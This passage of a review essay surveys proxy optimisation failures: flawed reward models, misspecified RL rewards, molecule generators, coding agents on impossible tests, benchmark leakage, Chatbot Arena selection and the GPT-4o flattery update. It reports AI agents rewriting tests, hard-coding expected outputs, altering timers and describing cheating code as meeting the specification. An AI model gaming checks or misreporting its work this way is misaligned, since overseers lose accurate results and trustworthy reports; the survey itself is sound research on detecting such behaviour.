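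According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, since human evaluators often lack information too. But Wen's paper doesn't mention this choice, and a developer who noticed that a reward model wasn't given the source text would normally fix that.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't overturned the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing when it is wrong. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either, although they found that its code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They also accept that optimising for approval can reward misleading people, and that this has happened in products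 trained on users' feedback. A well-known example is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Predicting human-rated gains

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, ask whether developers can predict how much human ratings will improve before they optimise a proxy. Their method needs a sample of texts that several people have rated. Let J be a text's human rating, r its proxy score, $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of that score, and K the KL divergence. For small K,

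$$\text{gain in human rating} \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\text{Cov}(J,r)}{\sigma_r}.$$

The first term comes from multiplying each text's probability by $e^{sz}$ and rescaling, where z is the text's proxy score in standard deviations from the mean. For small s, the average human rating rises by about s times the covariance of J and z, and the KL divergence is about s²/2. Substituting s = √(2K) gives A√K. The second term corrects for curvature, and a negative B means the gain is slowing down. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to their best-of-n results, but Choi and colleagues estimate the coefficients before any optimisation.

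They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts in each dataset and used them to predict the gain for the rest. The tests covered summaries, translations and stories, with either one person's ratings or GPT-4o's scores as the proxy. At 0.10 nats, average human ratings had risen in all four settings, and the typical prediction error was between 4% and 17% of the gain.

This is good evidence that gentle optimisation of a reasonable proxy improves human ratings, but it can't show at what point, if any, stronger optimisation starts to lower them. The range tested stopped short of even best-of-2 sampling, which moves the distribution 0.19 nats when no scores tie. The main tests also only reweighted existing texts, without training a model. A separate experiment did train one, but the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved, and the target came from a reward model rather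 than from people.

### How well model judges stand in for people

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. On a standard measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 100, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong verifier 80, and the weak verifier 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure, the strong verifier agreed with the experts as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

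The weak verifier was only about 5 points behind on these ordinary answers, yet it did much worse once a policy trained against it. The experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not from the policies in the experiment, so their agreement with the panel may not carry over to heavily optimised answers.

Human raters with little time are not necessarily a better training target than rubrics. Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged 31% to 43% of the answers even before training. Tests with known answers avoid the weaknesses of both kinds of judge. Fan and Yoon used PubMedQA, a test with expert answers to questions about medical research abstracts. Ordinary rubric training raised accuracy in three models, from 52.6% to 72.4%, from 44.2% to 70.0% and from 48.0% to 51.6%. The rubrics included the correct answer, so grading was much easier for the verifier than it would be for open-ended medical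 advice.

Fan and Yoon's own method gives credit only for content that the answer contains and supports, and it revises the rubric during training. It raised the three models' accuracy further, to between 72.0% and 78.4%. Changing only the training algorithm brought them to between 70.8% and 76.6%, so most of the extra improvement didn't require the new grading method.

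## Experiments: game scores, molecular design and coding tests

Reward models, rubric graders and human raters can all score an answer wrongly. An explicit formula or test always returns what its rules specify, but optimising it can still produce bad results if those rules omit or misstate part of the target.

### Traffic, epidemics, insulin and a video game

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of how proxy failure depends on the optimiser. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies, each paired with a target they could also calculate.

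The proxies had three kinds of flaw. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right quantities but gives one of them, such as the penalty for changing lanes, too little weight. A proxy with an *ontological* error replaces one quantity with another, for example by using average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong *scope* covers too few places or times, for example by measuring speed only near a junction.

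As the agents' networks grew, the target score fell for five of the nine proxies: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four with an ontological error, and the only one with the wrong scope. Pan and colleagues built the proxies to be flawed, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail in general.

Average speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow, but maximising it can make the average commute longer. Suppose 19 cars are on a motorway and a self-driving car is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops on the slip road, the other 19 can travel at 25, which raises the average speed of all 20 to 23.75. The average commute still gets longer, because the stopped car's passengers never arrive. In the simulation, small networks let the car merge, while larger ones stopped it.

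In four of the five failures, the target dropped suddenly at a certain network size, because the agent switched to a different strategy. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller networks would have missed the drop.

Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable without enlarging their networks. When they let an agent control a car's acceleration in finer steps, the proxy stayed roughly constant and the target fell. More testing for infections had a similar but weaker effect in the epidemic task. Neither result is a strict reversal, because the proxy didn't rise.

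A proxy can also survive one kind of pressure and fail under another. A misweighted Riverraid proxy caused no decline as networks grew, but when an agent trained on it for longer, the target rose and then fell. Another Riverraid proxy worked well. It rewarded the plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible, while the target was the game score. Larger networks generally did better on both, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints. (A few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start, which also earned a high proxy score.)

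Two of the five failures count as failures only if one accepts the researchers' choice of target. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the target was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who puts cost first. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The target score fell because it included a political penalty for restrictions imposed before the public could see a crisis.

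### A missing control in molecular design

Chemists use programs to propose drug molecules that a predictive model scores highly. Renz and colleagues (2019) reported in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* that such programs can fail in ways that the usual performance measures miss. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) reproduced one of their experiments in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* and disputed its interpretation.

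Renz and colleagues split a set of molecules that laboratories had already tested against a protein into two halves. They then trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active. The first was trained on one half and supplied the score to optimise. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. During optimisation, the first classifier's score climbed, while the scores from the other two levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimiser was exploiting peculiarities of the first classifier or its data.

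Selection alone could also produce the gap, without any exploitation, through the regressional mechanism. If the classifiers already disagree about ordinary molecules, the molecules that the first classifier scores highest will tend to get lower scores from the others.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by setting some molecules aside before training and scoring them with all three classifiers before any optimisation. If these ordinary molecules show as large a gap as optimised molecules with the same first score, the gap is no evidence of exploitation. A larger gap for the optimised molecules means the optimiser has probably found something that ordinary selection would not.

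Langevin and colleagues found that the gap existed before optimisation. For one protein, EGFR, the first classifier gave its top-rated set-aside molecules scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but the classifier trained on the other half of the data scored the same molecules below 0.2. From such comparisons they calculated the range of scores to expect at each stage of optimisation, and the actual scores never fell below that range.

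They then built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed at the start, one by placing very similar molecules in the two halves and the other by making the classifiers less prone to fitting noise. Optimisation produced no major gap in either task. They also started the optimisers from the set-aside molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large chemical database, so the better starting point may partly explain the result.

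This undermines the original inference, but Langevin and colleagues accept that exploitation may still occur. Their evidence about ordinary molecules is also limited. The EGFR dataset had 842 molecules, 40 of them active, so a tenth of it would include about four active ones. They added computer-generated variants to get smoother estimates.

Either explanation could account for the disappointing molecules, but the remedies differ. Better data and models should help if the classifiers disagree from the start, while limiting the search may help more if the optimiser is finding unusual exploits.

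Agreement between classifiers didn't guarantee useful molecules. Even in the two new tasks, one program produced structures with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains of sulphur atoms that no chemist would consider drug-like. All three classifiers can make the same mistake, just as groups of reward models all gave higher scores to stock formats. The real target is a drug that works, which none of the classifiers' scores measures directly.

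A score based on a molecule's physical fit has similar gaps. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) optimised only a docking score, which estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The best-scoring molecules were greasy and unreasonable as drugs. In earlier work it cites, the best molecules from three other programs scored only 0.22 to 0.32 on a drug-likeness scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own experiment was a single run, meant to illustrate how exploitable the docking score is.

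### Tests that no correct program can pass

Software tests are a common proxy for correct code. A test runs part of a program and checks whether the output matches an expected value. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often coding agents exploit tests. They altered the tests in two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (faults in real software projects), to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might require a function to return 2 for a certain input, while the altered test expects 3. A correct program fails the altered test, so any program that passes has violated the specification.

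Some versions had one test with the wrong expected value, while others had two tests that required incompatible results. On SWE-bench problems with incompatible tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. With a single wrong value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems but only 2.9% of the short ones.

Some agents rewrote the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, or created objects that compared as equal to anything. Some programs counted how many times the test had called them and gave a different answer the second time.

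Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions.

| Change | Problems | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short | GPT-5: 92% → 1%; o3: over 85% → 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% → 54%; Opus 4.1: 55% → 50% |
| Permission to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% → 9%; o3: 49% → 12%; much less effect on Opus 4.1 |
| Hidden tests | SWE-bench | Near zero |
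| Several attempts with feedback | SWE-bench | Average over all models: 33% → 38% |

Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable problems. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it couldn't stop an agent from writing code for a particular test input.

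The loosest instructions told agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the cheating under those instructions came from having to choose between conflicting orders. Because no honest solution can pass the benchmark, its cheating rates also don't measure how often agents cheat when a correct solution would pass.

### Pressure and unclear priorities

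Criminologists have long argued that people are more likely to break rules when they can't reach a goal by legitimate means, or when they face failure and criticism. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested whether these ideas predict how AI models behave, without claiming that the models feel anything.

The researchers wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Some agents also read that they had failed repeatedly or faced a shutdown. Half the agents read that a human auditor would review every file change. Each model completed 120 runs.

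| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs with a clear explanation to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

In 97% of cheating runs, the agents' reasoning showed that they had recognised the contradiction. Kimi and Gemini both cheated often, but Kimi usually said that it had broken the specification, whereas Gemini often described its code as if it met the specification. A user who relied on the agents' reports would therefore be more likely to miss Gemini's cheating.

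The evidence about pressure is weaker. In the five models that Ozer and Nti preregistered, pressure raised cheating and the auditor's presence lowered it, but neither effect remained statistically significant after correction for multiple hypotheses. In a later breakdown of the three preregistered models that cheated, repeated failure raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the threat of shutdown made no difference. The auditor reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75% and by Kimi from 95% to 43%, but had little effect on DeepSeek or Qwen.

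Clearer instructions had a much larger effect. Ozer and Nti added a statement that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs with this statement, whereas the five that had cheated before did so in 88% of comparable runs without it. The statement both set a priority and allowed models to leave a test failing, so the experiment can't show which part mattered more.

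Ozer and Nti also asked the models directly whether they would take shortcuts in workplace dilemmas. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, so its stated choices did not predict its 86% cheating rate.

Earlier answers in a conversation can exaggerate the effect of pressure. In a separate questionnaire, models chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised a standard measure of impatience 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation, but 12.6-fold when the model had already answered the same questions. Ozer and Nti suggest that a model takes a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

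### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn from one another's submissions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, and the instructions forbade agents from writing code for particular test inputs. Agents could write "ABORT" and explain the problem.

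Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. After seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of Luna agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With one accepted cheat in view, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

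An accepted cheat could spread because other agents take it as permission or because it shows them how to pass. Vaid's experiments support both explanations. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they were in teams, had an empty record and did not read that statement. But an example was often enough on its own, as 54 of 84 agents copied a cheat that came with neither a label nor that statement.

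Catching a cheat only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. When a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the example cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already showed it as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

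Vaid also planted a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating may therefore not spread on every task, and all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test.

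### Whether more capable models cheat more

Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to get worse as models become more capable. Most of Pan and colleagues' results fit that prediction, and Zhong and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the original benchmarks generally cheated more. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. By autumn 2026, models released around the same time ranged from 0% to 100% on Ozer and Nti's tasks. General capability alone is unlikely to explain that range.

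Part of the difference is that Pan and colleagues' agents learned only from the proxy. Larger networks could find better ways to raise the proxy score, but they had no other information about what the researchers wanted. A coding agent also reads the specification, which describes the target. Greater capability may help it find an exploit, but may also help it notice a faulty test and report it. Whether it exploits the test or reports it depends on its earlier training and its instructions.

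Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate the effect of capability, because developers also train them differently. Rankings can also change with the task. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A low cheating rate may also mean that a model couldn't carry out the cheat, though that can't explain runs in which the model reported the faulty test.

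### Three ways to optimise the same flawed score

A developer can optimise a model for a test score by training its weights, selecting among its outputs, or revising its standing instructions. Wahi compares these methods in a mathematical framework but does not test them against each other on a language model.

| | Weight training | Selecting outputs | Revising prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | Which candidate the system returns | Instructions, examples or memory |
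| What carries over to later tasks | The trained behaviour | Nothing, unless developers also tune the selection | The new text |
| Usual limit | Computing time or a KL penalty | Number of candidates | Length or number of edits |
| What people can inspect | Parameters that are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choice | Readable text with effects that are hard to predict |

GPT-5's results on the short impossible problems show how these methods can reach the same behaviour. It cheated in about 1% of runs with the strict instructions and 92% with looser ones. Any method that raises cheating from 1% to 92% has to move the policy by at least

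$$0.92\log\frac{0.92}{0.01} + 0.08\log\frac{0.08}{0.99} \approx 4.0 \text{ nats}.$$

Changing a few sentences of the instructions was enough. The instructions made no significant difference to GPT-5's scores on the original problems, so an automatic prompt optimiser would have had little basis for selecting the strict version. If some of the optimiser's tests were faulty, it would have had a basis for selecting a looser one.

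Selection can also undo the benefit of strict instructions. Suppose each run has an independent 1% chance of cheating, and the developer keeps any run that passes the faulty tests. With ten runs, the chance of keeping a cheat is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 252 runs, it is 92%. (If the 1% came from a single problem on which the model always cheats, extra runs would make no difference to the others.)

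Selection returns only what the model already writes, so an exploit that appears once in a million runs has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in 100 draws. Weight training may make such an exploit common if it finds intermediate steps that also raise the score, and the behaviour can then carry over to new tasks. Wahi shows that if one method can produce every policy that another can, its largest possible gap between proxy and target is at least as big as the other's. That doesn't rank the three methods in general, because researchers would first have to show that one can produce every policy another can, and a method may never find the worst policy it could produce.

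A revised prompt also affects every later task, but a person can read the change and reverse it. Wahi describes an incident in which incorrect labels led an optimiser to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. A reviewer could spot such a deletion, but an instruction to use certain vocabulary might look harmless.

In Vaid's shared record, an automated test selects which submissions to label as accepted. Other agents then see the accepted submissions, so the selection also changes their context. Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

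## Observation: reused benchmarks and deployed AI products

Each score from a hidden test reveals a little about its answers. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and somebody enters 1,000 programs that guess at random. The luckiest program will score about 51.6%. If the entrant then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question, the combined program will score about 60% on this test, but still 50% on new questions.

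Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because the entrant uses earlier scores to decide what to submit next. With n test questions and k models chosen in advance, the largest error in the scores is of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, but an adaptive strategy like the vote can push it up to order $\sqrt{k/n}$ (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*). Going from 1,000 models to 4,000 raises the first figure by 10% and doubles the second. By 2019, researchers had been reusing some popular test sets for almost ten years, so they had good reason to expect badly inflated scores.

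### Kaggle competitions and new image tests

Kaggle hosts competitions to build predictive models and randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition but learn their private scores only at the end. The public score is the proxy, and the private score is a nearly ideal measure of the target, which is accuracy on new data of the same kind.

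Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Private scores closely tracked public ones in 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. The researchers also examined the top 10% of submissions in the four of these 34 competitions with the most submissions (one had 35,000), where overfitting should be worst. The two scores differed by about one percentage point at most.

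Five competitions had larger average gaps. One had not split its data randomly, and the others had very small test sets, such as 90 public examples or recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these gaps as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the best submissions. Their reassuring result therefore applies to large, randomly split test sets, and they suggest a minimum of about 10,000 examples.

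Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, had to build their own unused test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that test whether a program can identify what a picture shows. They collected new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

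The ranking of the models hardly changed, however. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but they generally lost less than older ones. On CIFAR-10 the relationship was roughly

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7,$$

so an improvement from 90% to 95% on the old test corresponded to one from 79% to 88% on the new one. A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a harder test tends to produce one anyway, as the gap between the two tests has to close when scores approach 100%. The stable ranking is more convincing.

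Recht and colleagues also showed that small choices in collecting images could account for the drop. When they used the images that human annotators most often matched to the label, average ImageNet accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test, instead of 12 points lower. They say they can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

### Why reuse did so little damage

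Mania and colleagues' explanation is that researchers build similar models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both wrong on 85% of images, rather than the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Similar models tend to be lucky on the same images, so testing many of them gives fewer separate chances of a misleading score. Taking this into account roughly quadrupled the estimate of how many models ImageNet could reliably evaluate. The protection should weaken if an optimiser tries very different kinds of model.

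Limiting feedback can also help. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which updates its published score only after a sufficiently large improvement. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu tested a stricter version on AI agents that do machine-learning research. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best.

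An agent that makes 50 attempts and improves seven times can receive about 14 million different sequences of feedback up to its last improvement. Its final model can depend on the validation set (the data used to compare attempts) only through that sequence. If N is the number of sequences, n the number of validation examples and δ the accepted chance of being wrong, the validation score differs from true accuracy by at most

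$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 examples and an overall confidence of 95% across the seven improvements, this is 4.7 points. On all eight datasets that Bertran and colleagues tried, the agents did as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores. The agents also showed no sign of overfitting when they saw full scores, which suggests that they mostly found methods that work in general.

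The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agent had never used. Some agents had trained on the validation examples, and their performance on unseen data stalled or got worse while the validation score kept rising. The team also shrank some validation sets or added wrong labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the overfitting was due to the instruction rather than access to the examples.

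Even choosing a model's training settings on the test set may do little harm if everyone does it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models for image and language tasks and found that tuning this way caused a real but usually small inflation in scores. Rankings barely changed when all the models had the same advantage. But Fregonara and colleagues also cite work by Koleiev and colleagues in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of drug-property leaderboards.

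Choosing settings on a separate validation set isn't completely safe either. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from excessive tuning in about 60% of runs. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary, the harm in the other runs was usually mild, but the chosen settings sometimes worked worse than simple defaults.

### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

The main complaint about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, is that developers have unequal access to it. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of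 the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these developers.

Part of the benefit from choosing the best of 27 is luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who can pick the highest score benefits from this error. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The highest of 27 scores for identical models would then be about 20 points too high on average.

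The effect of luck shrinks as people vote on the released model. LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested much larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena also objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck is more credible.

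New votes don't remove real differences between versions. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, although some of that gap may be noise too. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find the version people prefer. This is reasonable if the target is to please Arena visitors, but Singh and colleagues care about general quality. They found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks, which is close to a plateau in general quality. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to the Arena itself.

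The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first response for not addressing the main point. As he argued, a leaderboard that lets companies hide their unsuccessful entries encourages them to game it. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it will label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive. This should remove most of the effect of luck on the score. But the announced changes did not include Singh and colleagues' recommendation to publish every private score.

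### When models have seen the questions

Kaggle competitors never saw the test answers, but developers train language models on enormous collections of text that may include published benchmarks and their solutions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models that have had only general training) on 20 benchmarks. After a model answered a question, the researchers let it keep writing and checked whether it reproduced other test questions word for word, together with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and copied a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

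The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE dropped from 85.2 to 68.6 and went from first place to last, while two of the other models lost less than 2 points. ERNIE's drop may overstate how much it gained from the leak, because it might have answered many of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them. The published figures can also be used to calculate its score on the questions it did not reproduce.

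| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Score on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 96% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the remaining questions. Either leakage inflated these scores only slightly, or ERNIE had also learned questions that it didn't recite. The HumanEval figure is based on only six problems. The experiment shows that the leak happened, but a new set of questions would better measure how much ERNIE gained from it.

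*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased the questions in six benchmarks. Most models' scores fell, but their order stayed largely the same, much as it had with the new ImageNet images. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reran a test called MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 known programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi stayed ahead, and part of the drop may be because the changed tasks were harder.

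On 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Kimi stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, whereas its predecessor did so on one. In one task, which was to write a harmony in the style of Bach, the researchers prompted Kimi to list its instructions. It listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, which were not in the task description.

Rankings have been less stable on software-repair benchmarks, where weak tests and leaked solutions both distort scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 SWE-bench problems. The top five agents lost 14.6 points on average, the leader fell to fifth, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places by chance, so the lost points are more informative than the number of rank changes. Jain's study for the coding company Cursor, *Reward hacking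 is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that 63% of one Claude model's successes on a related benchmark came from looking up the known fix. The model's scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted web access.

Benchmark errors can also make models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith report in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. That share doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that the model often got wrong.

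These cases suggest that reusing a test is much less dangerous than revealing its contents. Modern benchmarks tend to report results for many tasks, which gives more feedback than a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proposes a way to limit this feedback. Users would choose how much each task counts, and an evaluator with a hidden test set would report only an estimate of the best score so far under that weighting.

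### The GPT-4o update

A product used by millions has no equivalent of Kaggle's private score. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In its public explanation, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model. It changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

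This is probably a reversal, since the model did well on the measures OpenAI was watching and the company then judged it worse than the old one. But nobody published a measure of whether users got better or worse advice. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial to OpenAI by itself, but the company thought the combination may have caused the problem, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

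The failure was hard to miss with so many users, and OpenAI repaired it quickly. Users would have been much less likely to notice a slight loss of accuracy, and OpenAI would have had little reason to publicise it.

### Reward hacking in tests by outsiders and developers

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one task that rewarded fast programs, o3 altered the timer. On a broader set of software tasks, METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 runs. It suggested that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see their full scoring code. This fits the contrast between Kaggle and leaked benchmarks, though METR's two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

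Developers also measure reward hacking themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said they were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to such behaviour. This is decent evidence of improvement on those tasks, but it doesn't measure how often customers encounter the behaviour in ordinary work. The developer chooses the tasks, decides what counts as a shortcut and may train later models with the same tests in mind.

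### Engagement on social media

Social media companies have long ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and shares. Researchers can separately measure one plausible target of this proxy by asking users what they want to see.

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter by collecting posts from each participant's ranked feed and from the chronological feed they would otherwise have seen, then asking for their opinions on both. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users slightly preferred its posts overall, but they didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Engagement ranking seems to have helped a little on average but failed for political posts. Stated preferences are also a proxy, since people may say they want more serious posts than they enjoy reading.

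The audit compared feeds at one moment, so it couldn't show what happens when people use a different feed for months. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, tested this around the 2020 US election by moving randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, as one would expect after removing a system that optimises engagement. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. The change had no significant effect on political polarisation.

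## Field studies: targets in hospitals and schools

Hospitals and schools provide some of the best evidence of what happens when people's jobs or pay depend on a number. Researchers can sometimes compare organisations that were judged by such a number with similar ones that weren't. They can also check the results against an outcome that carried no reward, such as patients' survival or scores on a different exam.

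### Waiting times in England

From 2001, the Department of Health gave each health service organisation (or "trust") in England an annual star rating based on about 50 indicators. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Officials called the required numbers "targets", but they were proxies for better care, which involves more than shorter waits.

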